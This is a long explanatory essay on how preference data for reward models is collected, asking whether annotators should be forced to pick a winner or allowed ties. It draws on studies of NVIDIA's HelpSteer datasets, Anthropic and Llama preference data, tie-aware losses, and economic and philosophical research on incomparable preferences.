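Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether a model learns better from annotators' reasons than from their choices alone. They trained a language model to read two responses, write an explanation like the annotators', and then pick the better one. They compared it on RewardBench with models trained on simpler labels. All the models were built from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

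| What the model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Written reasons followed by the winner | 88.1 |
| Only the winner, as the text "Response 1" or "Response 2" | 90.0 |
| Only the winner, with the Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| The winner and preference strength, with a scaled Bradley–Terry loss | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from a model trained on helpfulness ratings | 93.7 |

A further adjustment of the last model's weights raised its score to 94.1.

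The first two rows give the fairest comparison for judging written reasons, because the model's task differs only in whether it must also produce them. Leaving them out raised the score by 1.9 points. The 5.6-point gap between the first model and the last is a poor measure of what the reasons contribute, because the last model gives each response a score instead of writing text and was also trained on preference strength and a second set of ratings.

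About three quarters of that overall loss came from mathematics and coding, one of the four categories that RewardBench averages. The model trained on reasons scored 84.9 in that category, against 90.9 for the model trained only on winners. HelpSteer2 had no coding prompts, so the annotators' explanations gave the model little to imitate in that category. The model trained on reasons did better on difficult general conversations, the category closest to the training data, with 82.2 against 80.0.

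That advantage may not be reliable. When Wang and colleagues used one explanation per task instead of up to three, the score on difficult conversations fell to 71.7. They caution that a larger dataset or more structured explanations might change the result, since theirs had only about 6,600 tasks and the annotators wrote freely.

The test can't show whether reasons would help a model recognize ties, because NVIDIA had already removed the explanations that called two responses equal and every RewardBench pair has a winner. The test also covered only one use of the reasons, having a model imitate them. A researcher could also read them to find out why annotators disagreed, or to check whether a "slightly better" vote was really a tie.

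Later results suggest that writing an explanation before judging does not in itself make a model's judgments worse. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained models to write their own analysis and then score the responses. The models earned rewards for using the right format and for matching the annotators' scores and rankings, not for reproducing their reasons. One of them scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, while the best ordinary reward model scored 82.4%. But it started from a model already trained to reason through problems. The same method reached only 72.5% when it started from an ordinary Llama model.

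### Rewriting a poor response

An annotator who gets two bad replies can also write a better one. Anthropic let its annotators edit a reply and stored the edited version as better than the original, replacing the first comparison. For example, if the replies give the time in Singapore as 8 pm and 10 pm, and both are wrong, the annotator might correct "8 pm" to "5 am the next day." The reward model then learns to prefer the right answer to a wrong one, which is more useful than learning to prefer 8 pm to 10 pm.

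Llama 3's annotators could edit the response they had chosen, and Meta ranked the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Ranking three responses gives three pairs instead of one. In the Singapore example, the correct time now ranks above both wrong times, but 8 pm still ranks above 10 pm.

Editing is less helpful when two responses are good in different ways. An annotator might add the best lines of the touching toast to the funny one. Anthropic's method would record that the combined toast is better than the funny one, but record nothing about the touching one. Meta's would also record that the funny toast is better than the touching one, which is the judgment the annotator wanted to avoid.

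For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA had one group of people write feedback on responses and another group edit the responses to follow that feedback. Wang and colleagues didn't send editors any response that most annotators had rated "perfectly helpful," because it needed no improvement, or "not helpful," because it would have needed a complete rewrite.

Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. NVIDIA called these "bad edits," had people redo the tasks, and trained a reward model to prefer the new versions. Many of the bad edits may have been careless, since they shortened responses by 122 characters on average and deleting text is easier than writing it. But an edit would get the same label if the editor ignored the feedback because it was mistaken. NVIDIA had also already dropped the feedback that differed most from the rest, so both steps could remove disagreement.

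The written feedback seems to have helped a little on hard tasks. On Arena Hard, an automated test with difficult prompts, a model trained to edit responses with feedback scored 86.4, while one trained without it scored 84.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model trained without feedback scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4.

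NVIDIA released feedback on 81,642 responses, drawn from the same collection as the preference data. The feedback seems to leave out most of the views of annotators who voted "neither." For general, STEM and multilingual tasks, the feedback data has exactly two responses for every pair in the preference data, so NVIDIA probably removed the same pairs from both. Only the coding data has more, with 690 extra responses, enough for 345 pairs.

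### Explanations in the first person

Meta's more recent Community Alignment dataset gives annotators more freedom to explain their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons collected from 3,603 people in five countries. Annotators chose one of four responses and were told to follow their own opinion, not what they thought the company might value. The data includes a written explanation for 44% of the comparisons. The paper's example explanation begins "I preferred Response D," a phrase that HelpSteer3's rules discouraged.

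Annotators can therefore admit doubt, but they are under some pressure not to. Reviewers rated samples of the explanations as high, medium or low quality, and Meta removed annotators who repeatedly wrote poor ones. This discourages copied or empty comments, but it may also discourage annotators from writing that two responses seemed equally good and they chose at random. All explanations had to be in English, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages, so some annotators had to describe fine distinctions in a second language.

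Community Alignment also has a "reject" button with a list of reasons, but the instructions reserve it for problems with the chat or the software. People who disliked all four responses still had to choose one, and they could say so only if Meta asked them for an explanation. In an earlier exploratory study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues had invited participants to describe a different response if none of those shown met their expectations.

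## Does forcing a choice produce better training data?

Forcing a choice helps if it makes annotators notice real differences between responses they would otherwise have called tied. If they only guess, the company gets noisy labels in place of ties, or biased labels if the guesses follow a habit. There is some evidence for each outcome, but little on which is most common.

### Do small differences carry information?

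Comparing two long answers carefully can take minutes, and a tie button lets annotators skip that work in a second. Survey researchers have the same worry about "no opinion" options. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues examined nine experiments from three household surveys in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). People with less education and those who put little effort into answering were most likely to choose these options, and people also chose them more often late in a survey. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was left out, although they should have been if many people had started inventing opinions.

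This supports forcing a choice, but annotation differs from a survey. A survey respondent may have thought about taxes for years, while an annotator has only just read both responses. "No opinion" is also closer to "unsure" than to "equally good," which is a definite judgment.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data provide more direct evidence. Annotators scored the two responses separately before comparing them. Wang and colleagues found that annotators still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. They conclude that comparisons capture finer differences than scores do.

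Part of that 45.5% is probably chance. If three annotators see no difference and each chooses at random, all three pick the same response a quarter of the time. If every pair had three votes and annotators without a preference chose at random, real preferences would account for about 27% of the equal-score pairs. That is still a lot of information to lose, though the true share could be lower because some pairs had more than three annotators and the guidelines told everyone to break ties in favor of the shorter response.

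Annotators may not need to be forced to pick a winner. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated single responses from 1 to 7 and also compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. They chose "equal" in 30.9% of 500 comparisons. Yet when two responses had the same rating, people still picked a winner about two thirds of the time. Seeing responses side by side may therefore be enough to bring out small differences, even when annotators can choose a tie.

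Some of those winners were probably noise too. When neither the ratings nor the comparison produced a tie, they gave different winners about a third of the time.

### When a guess is as good as a tie

A coin toss has the same average effect on the reward model as a tie, as the gradients in the first section showed. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. The training loss is linear in the target t, so the average loss over many random targets equals the loss at their average. Two response formats with the same average target therefore train the reward model the same way in the long run.

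Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B if they had to choose. A forced choice gives 80 votes for A and 20 for B per 100 people. With a tie button, the same people might give 60 votes for A and 40 ties. If each tie counts as 0.5, the average target is 0.8 in both cases, and the best-fitting score difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

With limited data, the ties are better. Each coin toss puts the gradient 0.5 above or below the value a tie would give. The typical error in the average is about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce a reward model's tendency to fit random noise. In their experiments, models trained on labels with more levels were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on other data. Including some ties also helped when the total number of training pairs stayed the same. A dataset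 of only ties would be useless, since a model could fit it perfectly by giving every response the same score.

The proof assumes that changing the format doesn't change the average target. To make this more likely, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This definition gives the label a precise value, but annotators then have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

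The same arithmetic applies to people who aren't paying attention. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who occasionally see two responses and click on one. Their model of the chance that a user picks the first response is

1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the share of all people who prefer it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who always tosses a coin to 1 for someone who always reads carefully. If p is 0.8 and η is 0.5, the user picks the first response 65% of the time. The score difference that fits these clicks best is about 0.6 instead of 1.4.

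If this user had a tie button and pressed it whenever they weren't paying attention, the average target would still be 0.65. Forcing this user to choose helps only if it also makes them read the responses. With a tie button, though, the company could drop the ties, and 80% of the remaining clicks would be for the first response, which is the correct share.

Dropping ties thus helps when annotators are careless but discards evidence when they are careful. Under a forced choice, the company can't use "equal" votes to tell the two groups apart. Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with a stronger and a weaker model, since an attentive user should favor the stronger one more often. But someone who reads closely and often finds the two models equally good will also split their votes evenly, and the method would misclassify them as careless.

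### When guesses follow a habit

A guess is not equivalent to a tie if it depends on something in the text. Suppose annotators see no difference in quality in 100 pairs, but pick the shorter response 70 times. The best-fitting score difference is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of the shorter response, whereas random guesses would give zero on average. Collecting more data averages out random guesses, but it makes the reward model fit a consistent habit like this one more closely.

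Favoring a position on the screen is less harmful. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, without using their order, so a habit of picking the second response adds random noise to the labels if the order is random. It causes bias only if the order is related to the text, for instance because one model usually supplies the second response.

Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% of tasks against 36.5%). They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favored what they had read last. Annotators also gave second responses higher helpfulness scores, which is consistent with either explanation because they gave the scores and preferences in the same task.

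Most of the second response's lead came from weak preferences. Annotators rated the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, while stronger preferences were nearly even, at 23.1% and 21.7%. This looks more like a habit of choosing the second response in close calls than a difference in quality, because if the second responses were simply better, we might expect at least as clear a lead among strong preferences.

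The order of the responses does matter for a model that reads both together. When Wang and colleagues trained such a model to explain its preference and pick a winner, adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped raised its RewardBench score from 86.8 to 88.1.

Swapping the order of the responses can also reveal a tie. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge every pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its choice changed. As a result, 47.1% of its comparisons ended up as ties. A company could do the same with people at twice the cost. This would detect everyone who always picks the second response and half of those who toss a coin, but no one who always picks the shorter response, because the order doesn't affect that choice.

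Research on shopping suggests that people also tend to settle for something safe when they can't decide but have to choose. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Simonson compared people who had to pick a product with people who could also choose none. The option to choose none drew disproportionately from compromise products and from those that were average in every respect.

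If annotators do the same, forcing a choice could teach a reward model to prefer bland responses. Suppose one birthday toast is pleasant throughout, and another has two wonderful jokes and a dull ending. Annotators who can't decide might mostly pick the pleasant one, although they would have called the pair a tie if allowed. The average target would then depend on the response format, contrary to an assumption in Liu and colleagues' proof. However, the finding concerns products, and a compromise needs at least three options, so it applies to pairs of chatbot responses only by analogy.

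### Can preference strength make up for weak choices?

A company that forces choices can still give the weakest ones less influence. This seems sensible, since Llama 2's reward model predicted "unsure" choices only slightly better than chance. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss that does so:

L = −m log s(d),

where m is 1 for "slightly better," 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better." This has the same effect as copying each "much better" pair three times. When the chosen response is already one point ahead, the gradient is −0.27 for a slight preference and −0.81 for a strong one. Unlike Meta's margin, m doesn't ask for a particular gap between the scores.

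The researchers compared three losses on the same data. The first two columns of the table give RewardBench scores for reward models trained from scratch and for reward models initialized from a model trained on helpfulness ratings. The last column gives Arena Hard scores for language models trained directly on the comparisons.

| Loss | Reward model from scratch | Reward model starting from ratings | Direct preference optimization |
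|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The scaled loss scored highest in every column, but its lead in the last is far smaller than the margin of error of nearly three points. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to report, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. On mathematics and coding, the plain loss scored highest among the models trained from scratch (97.9, against 96.0 for the scaled loss) but lowest among those that started from ratings (95.4, against 96.7).

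Wang and colleagues argue that the scaled loss is also less sensitive to annotators' mistakes, because mistakes are more common among slight preferences. That is plausible, but it is a reason to doubt that forcing people to choose when their preference is slight produces good data. None of the three losses treats a slight preference as a possible tie.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested fixed margins on HelpSteer3, with a reward model as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with margins beat one trained without them on 54.8% of 800 prompts, counting ties as half a win. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.6%, which is no clear difference.

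They also checked whether the strength ratings are informative. For each pair with at least three votes, they hid one annotator's vote and, if the others agreed on a winner, checked whether the hidden vote favored the same response.

| Average strength of the other votes | Hidden votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

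Even the weakest preferences predict agreement very well. Stronger ones seem to predict it better, but NVIDIA's filter could have produced that difference. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA removed pairs whose three closest votes were more than two points apart. If two visible votes favor the same response with an average strength above 1.5, at least one of them must be a 2 or a 3. A hidden vote for the other response would be at least three points away from that vote, so NVIDIA would have removed the pair. If NVIDIA used the same rule for HelpSteer3, agreement in the last two rows had to be 100%.

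Such a filter would also raise the figure in the first row. If the visible votes were 1 and 2, for example, the filter would have removed any opposing vote. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their result holds only when the other annotators agree, and doesn't mean that everyone agrees on HelpSteer3's stronger preferences. A fair test would need the votes NVIDIA collected before filtering.

### Reward models that expect ties

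Instead of converting a tie into a target of 0.5, a reward model can treat it as a third outcome. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a threshold θ to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(second wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(d))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model. When θ is 2 and the scores are equal, a win, a loss and a tie each have a probability of one third. If the first response scores one point higher, its chance of winning rises to 0.58, its chance of losing falls to 0.16, and the chance of a tie falls to 0.27.

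The first formula equals s(d − log θ), the expression in Meta's loss when the margin is log θ. Meta's margin leaves some probability unaccounted for, which the Rao–Kupper model assigns to ties.

The chance of a tie also equals (θ² − 1) times the product of the two win probabilities. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the loss for a tie is the sum of the losses for a win by each response, plus a constant. At d = 1 and θ = 2, the gradient is 0.58 − 0.16 = 0.42 for a tie and 0.23 for a soft label, so a tie pulls the scores together almost twice as strongly.

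*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* examines what happens if people behave according to this model but must choose a winner, and toss a coin when they see a tie. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on their choices still ranks the responses correctly, but it underestimates the gaps between them. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.90 when θ = 2, and 0.58 when θ = 5, where two equally good responses tie two thirds of the time. Soft labels shrink the gaps by exactly as much, since they have the same average effect as coin tosses. The finding therefore supports using a different model of ties, since adding a tie button alone would not solve the problem.

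The researchers then tried to undo this shrinkage on Anthropic's forced choices. With θ = 5, a very small language model's accuracy at predicting the preferred response rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. All four reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, so the test set may have contained only about 240 pairs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, two AI judges preferred its responses to those of an ordinarily trained model 56% and 54% of the time, excluding ties.

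To test training with ties without using human-labeled ones, they asked two language models whether the responses in each of Anthropic's more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2%), while Bansal and colleagues' human annotators called 30.9% of their comparisons equal. The responses and instructions were different, and Anthropic had already removed its weakest preferences, but the gap is so large that these AI labels are a doubtful substitute for human ties.

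The researchers trained models on data with different shares of ties, using either the Rao–Kupper loss or the ordinary one. The advantage of the Rao–Kupper loss grew with the share of ties and was largest when all the pairs were ties.

In that last comparison, the model trained only on ties with the Rao–Kupper loss should not have changed during training, because direct preference optimization starts with every score difference at zero, where a tie has no gradient. The other model presumably learned from the winners that Anthropic's annotators had picked in the same pairs. If so, the AI judges preferred a model with no preference training to one trained on forced choices between nearly equal responses. This is some evidence that such choices can do harm, but it comes from at most a few thousand pairs, with AI models as both labelers and judges.

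The Rao–Kupper model has two boundaries, at −log θ and log θ, with ties between them. Afsharrad and colleagues extend this idea to preference strength by learning the thresholds. On new pairs, their models predicted the annotator's rating to within one level about 85% of the time. On standard tests, they performed about as well as models trained with the margin and scaled losses, or better.

### Do the tests reward recognizing ties?

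RewardBench gives no credit for recognizing ties, but its successor, RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), includes questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the correct ones. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 1.5, the model scores both correct answers above the wrong one, but red and green differ by 0.4 while green and brown differ by only 0.1.

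This is a useful check on overconfidence, but these answers are tied because they are all correct. Correctness is easier to establish than whether people find two sympathetic messages equally comforting.

An evaluation can also favor reward models trained on data in the same format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with a reference response, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the responses one at a time, the two models' improvements were almost the same, at about 4 and 5 points. A reward model trained on forced choices might similarly look best when the judges must also choose.

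Bansal and colleagues dropped the ties before training, so their results don't show what soft labels would have added.

### Helping annotators see the difference

A company that wants annotators to look more closely could also make the responses easier to compare. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (*DxHF*, 2025) built a screen that breaks two long responses into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between similar claims. They had 160 people each judge five pairs with this screen and five with an ordinary one. On both screens, participants had to pick the more helpful response and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

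With the new screen, people agreed with the label in Anthropic's dataset 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% with the ordinary one, and took 18 seconds longer on average. Agreement improved more, by 6.4 points, among the 138 participants who reported some uncertainty. Some pairs that seem close are therefore probably just hard to read. A forced choice would record a guess in such cases, whereas a better screen would help the annotator find a reason to choose.

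Shi and colleagues treat Anthropic's label as the correct answer, but it records only one person's choice, made during a live conversation. The study also used just ten pairs. Splitting a response into claims works for factual answers, but the researchers say it works poorly for judging tone or style.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to label the same pairs with or without a tie button and then trained models on both sets of answers. Wang and colleagues came closest, comparing their forced choices with preferences derived from HelpSteer2's separate helpfulness scores. The response with the higher score won, and equal scores were in effect a tie.

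The forced choices produced better models. Further training on forced choices raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7, while training on the converted scores lowered it to 92.9. With direct preference optimization, the language model trained on forced choices scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval and 52.8 on Arena Hard, compared with 32.6 and 47.7 for the one trained on converted scores. Both scored lower on Arena Hard than the original model, which scored 55.7.

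This comparison changes two things at once, because the forced choices were also the only judgments in which annotators compared the responses directly. Direct comparison could explain much of the advantage, since Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that it brings out small differences even when ties are allowed.

To isolate the effect of forcing a choice, researchers would have to ask two groups of annotators to compare responses side by side and give only one group a tie button. They would then need to train on the answers from the group with the button twice, once with ties as soft labels and once with ties removed. Otherwise, a poor result could come from discarding the ties rather than from allowing them.

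## Can the surviving records tell indifference from a refusal to compare?

Even with a tie button, the records wouldn't show why someone pressed it. Suppose a woman writes that her father complained of chest pain one evening last week, she told him to lie down, and he died of a heart attack. She asks whether he would have lived if she had called an ambulance. A gentle reply says that she acted out of love and couldn't have known, but doesn't answer her medical question. A candid reply says that early treatment often saves lives, so an ambulance might have saved him, though no one can be sure.

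An annotator might decline to name a winner for at least four reasons. As in the earlier examples, they may be indifferent, find the replies incomparable, or be unsure which is better, perhaps because that depends on whether the woman wants the truth or reassurance. They might also refuse on principle because they think it is wrong to weigh a grieving person's comfort against honesty at all.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) defines two options as incommensurable if neither is better and they are not of equal value. Friendship and money are an example. Many people would never consider trading a friend for money, and Raz thinks this refusal is part of being a friend. It doesn't mean that they rank friendship above money. An annotator who always puts honesty first, by contrast, does have a ranking, so they pick the candid reply every time and a forced choice records their preference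 correctly.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal, a relation Chang calls parity. Applied here, the argument starts with a gentle reply so clumsy that it is clearly worse than the candid one, then makes it kinder in many tiny steps until it becomes the gentle reply above. Chang holds that no single step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the final pair must be comparable too. *Parity and Comparability* challenges this part of the argument. The dispute affects how a button should be worded, because an annotator who agrees with Chang would not press "cannot compare" but could accept "neither is better, and they are not equal."

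### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish equality from incomparability by slightly improving one option. Suppose an annotator has no preference between a gentle reply and a candid one, and someone then replaces a stilted phrase in the gentle reply with a warmer one. If the annotator considered the original replies exactly equal, they should now prefer the gentle one. If they found the originals incomparable, they may still decline to choose, even if they agree that the edit improved the gentle reply.

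This is not necessarily confused. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) traces one model of incomplete preferences to the economist Robert Aumann. In this model, a person has several ways of scoring options and prefers one option to another only if every way of scoring agrees. Suppose the gentle reply gets 3 for kindness and 1 for candor, and the candid reply gets 1 for kindness and 3 for candor. The annotator thinks kindness deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight but can't narrow the range any further. The improvement raises the gentle reply's kindness score from 3 to 3.2.

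| Reply | Kindness counts 40% | Kindness counts 50% | Kindness counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Gentle, improved | 1.88 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Candid | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The improved reply beats the original in every column, but it still loses to the candid reply in the first column. A larger improvement, in which the original gentle reply also answered part of the medical question and scored 2 for candor, would let it beat the candid reply at every weight in this range.

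A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it can use only one column. If it uses the middle one, the improved reply's score rises from 2.0 to 2.1 while the candid reply's stays at 2.0. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that annotators will choose the improved reply over the candid one with probability s(0.1), or 52.5%. This prediction is hard to check in practice, because it takes about 1,600 forced choices for the gap between 52.5% and 50% to reach twice the standard error.

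The conflict is clearer when annotators can decline to choose. Suppose the training data contains three judgments: no winner between the gentle and candid replies, no winner between the improved and candid replies, and a win for the improved reply over the gentle one. If the company enters the first two as ties with a target of 0.5, the best-fitting scores put the candid reply halfway between the other two, about 0.76 points from each. The model then predicts a 68% chance that the candid reply beats the gentle one and the same chance that the improved reply beats the candid one, although the annotator expressed neither preference.

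### Could the annotator just be unsure?

Failing the test doesn't prove incomparability, because people may overlook small differences, such as those between the three summaries in the InstructGPT example, which got slightly worse from first to last. The Rao–Kupper model, for example, includes a threshold for noticing differences, so two responses with slightly different scores can tie.

Researchers can partly check this explanation by improving the gentle reply in several steps, each large enough for the annotator to notice, and comparing each version with the candid reply. With a single fixed threshold, two of these versions can tie with the candid reply, but three cannot. If the annotator declines to choose in all three comparisons, a fixed threshold can't be the whole explanation. However, the threshold might not be fixed, because the gentle replies differ only in tone, and people may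 see differences in tone more sharply than differences between kindness and honesty.

Uncertainty is harder to rule out. An annotator who doesn't know what the woman wants may be too unsure for one warmer phrase to change their answer. It would help to ask what information would settle the question, because an unsure annotator can often name something, such as whether the woman has asked her doctor the same thing, while someone who finds the replies incomparable may have nothing to add. Another explanation is that "better" is vague, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Chang considers and rejects this explanation.

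### What happened when researchers gave people a way out

Economists have looked for incomplete preferences mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone the choice. Participants were offered a sure gain or a lottery with two equally likely prizes, and could commit in the first of two sessions or wait until the second. Those who committed early got a small bonus, so someone who was indifferent had no reason to wait. The researchers still found that preferences were significantly incomplete. In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan (2005) reports that the amount of indecision was also stable across lotteries with different levels of risk.

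This design rules out indifference better than uncertainty, because people may postpone a choice if they expect to know their preferences better later. Danan's interpretation rests on the explicit assumption that people postpone if and only if they are indecisive.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) used something close to the small-improvement test. Participants made 21 choices between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing their chosen color. The mix was unknown in one urn and known in the other, where it changed by five balls from one choice to the next. Participants could also select "I am indifferent between the two urns," in which case a random device chose for them. Anyone who gives each urn a single value should be indifferent at most once, because a five-ball change would make one urn worth more than the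 other.

Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% chose the "indifferent" option at least twice, and more than 35% chose it at least three times. The main analysis excluded 20 others who made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win, but including them gave similar results. In a new group offered a sure payment of €7.50 instead of the unknown urn, only about 10% chose "indifferent" more than once. Most people therefore seem to notice a difference of five balls, which counts against coarse discrimination as the explanation.

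Some participants may have liked leaving the choice to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tested this with an additional experiment in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. Among people with the repeated pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they preferred to randomize. The rest fit both explanations. Incompleteness is therefore clearly the better explanation for perhaps a quarter of all participants.

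In these results, people pressed a button labeled "indifferent" in a pattern that indifference can't explain. A tie in an annotation dataset might likewise come from someone who didn't think the responses were equal.

Nielsen and Rigotti had 639 online participants compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants had separate buttons for ranking one gamble higher, ranking the two "exactly the same," and saying that they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm learned each person's preferences from these answers, ignoring the "don't know" ones, and then chose a gamble for that person. Like a reward model, it learned from choices, but here people knew they could keep a comparison out of its training data by answering "don't know."

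About 39% of participants chose "don't know" at least once, but they chose it in only 2–3% of comparisons and "exactly the same" in 4.5%. They seemed to understand the difference between the two answers. When the two gambles were identical, 93% called them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In other comparisons, people tended to choose "exactly the same" for gambles with similar payouts and "don't know" for gambles with very different ones. This is roughly what we would expect if "don't know" captured incomparability.

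Telling new participants the exact odds made little difference, and 37% of them still chose "don't know" at least once. Doubt about the odds was therefore not the main cause of these answers. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were unsure of their own tastes. A "don't know" answer doesn't show whether someone had a preference they couldn't identify or no preference to identify.

The same participants also made every comparison without the two extra buttons. They then violated transitivity (for example, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the preferences they had stated when the buttons were available. They also reversed 14% of those preferences. Reversals tended to be more common on comparisons that other people had more often answered with "don't know," with a correlation of about 0.8. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) similarly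 found that people choosing headsets were more consistent when they could pay a small cost to defer the decision.

Forcing a choice did limited damage in these experiments, and Nielsen and Rigotti think it is a reasonable approximation for simple gambles. But "don't know" answers became much more common when the comparison was harder, with about half the participants giving that answer when the researchers wrote some payouts as convoluted formulas. Replies to a grieving woman are also hard to compare, though for different reasons, so the 2–3% figure is a poor guide to how often annotators would use such an option.

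### Which button would each annotator have pressed?

The table gives the most likely answers to the gentle and candid replies under each company's format, assuming the annotators followed instructions.

| Annotator | InstructGPT | Anthropic | Llama 2 | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Tie | Small A or small B | "Negligibly better / unsure" | "Slightly better," for the shorter reply |
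| Unsure | Tie, or a guess | Small A or small B | "Negligibly better / unsure" | "Slightly better," or skip |
| Finds them incomparable | Tie, or an arbitrary order | Small A or small B | "Negligibly better / unsure" | "Slightly better," or skip |
| Refuses on principle | Tie, or skip | Small A or small B, or ends the chat | "Negligibly better / unsure," or ends the chat | Skip, or "slightly better" |

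Someone reading the answers later could not infer the annotator's reason from them. Anthropic's and Meta's formats give all four annotators the same button. InstructGPT's and NVIDIA's skip options could distinguish some of them, but only if the reason for skipping was recorded. NVIDIA's "neither response is valid" option doesn't help, because both replies are usable. The "can't tell" key in the 2017 robot experiments could at least have separated the indifferent annotator from the others.

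We therefore can't conclude that the ties OpenAI dropped, or the weak preferences Anthropic removed, were refusals to compare, or that all of them were judgments of equality. Many were probably ordinary close calls.

InstructGPT's evaluation rule for tying outputs that were harmful or untruthful in different ways comes closest to covering a conflict of values, but as written it covers uncertainty about which output would do more harm. An annotator who knew exactly what harm each output would do, but could not rank a false belief against an insult, would probably have marked a tie too.

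Choices involving a third option could in theory help distinguish indifference from a refusal to compare. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that observed choices can sometimes separate the two attitudes. If an annotator is indifferent between two replies, for example, each should do equally well against any third reply. InstructGPT's annotators often ranked four or more outputs, but their rankings can't support this check because outputs with the same rank automatically have the same relation to every other output. If the gentle and candid replies are tied and the improved gentle reply ranks above the gentle one, it also ranks above the candid one, so the ranking format determines the result of the small-improvement test whether or not the annotator would have made that comparison.

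Llama 3's edited responses raise the same problem. An annotator who reluctantly picks the gentle reply and then improves it has done the first half of the test. Meta then ranked the edited version above both originals. Asking the annotator to compare the edited version with the rejected reply, and allowing them to decline, would have completed the test.

### Disagreement between people

A split vote between annotators is not evidence that any of them was undecided, since one may firmly prefer the gentle reply and another the candid one. Zhang and colleagues have released individual annotations for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, so outsiders can at least study such disagreements.

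MultiPref is especially useful because four people judged each of its 10,000 pairs and could call the responses tied. Even with that option, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs, leaving out those with only ties and slight preferences. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they sampled, formatting and unclear prompts to 20% each, and errors in the responses to only 14%.

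Some of these disagreements come from conflicting values. For example, when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other offers suggestions. Safety was a factor in 16% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and in none of those from HelpSteer2. In another 20% of the MultiPref sample, annotators disagreed about two ways of refusing the same request. These cases show that people apply different standards, but an annotator who prefers a refusal has still compared the two responses.

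Reward models handle such pairs badly. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, using either one majority label per pair or every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table gives the average win probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| No one opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
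| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Each response had a strong supporter | 82% | 69% |

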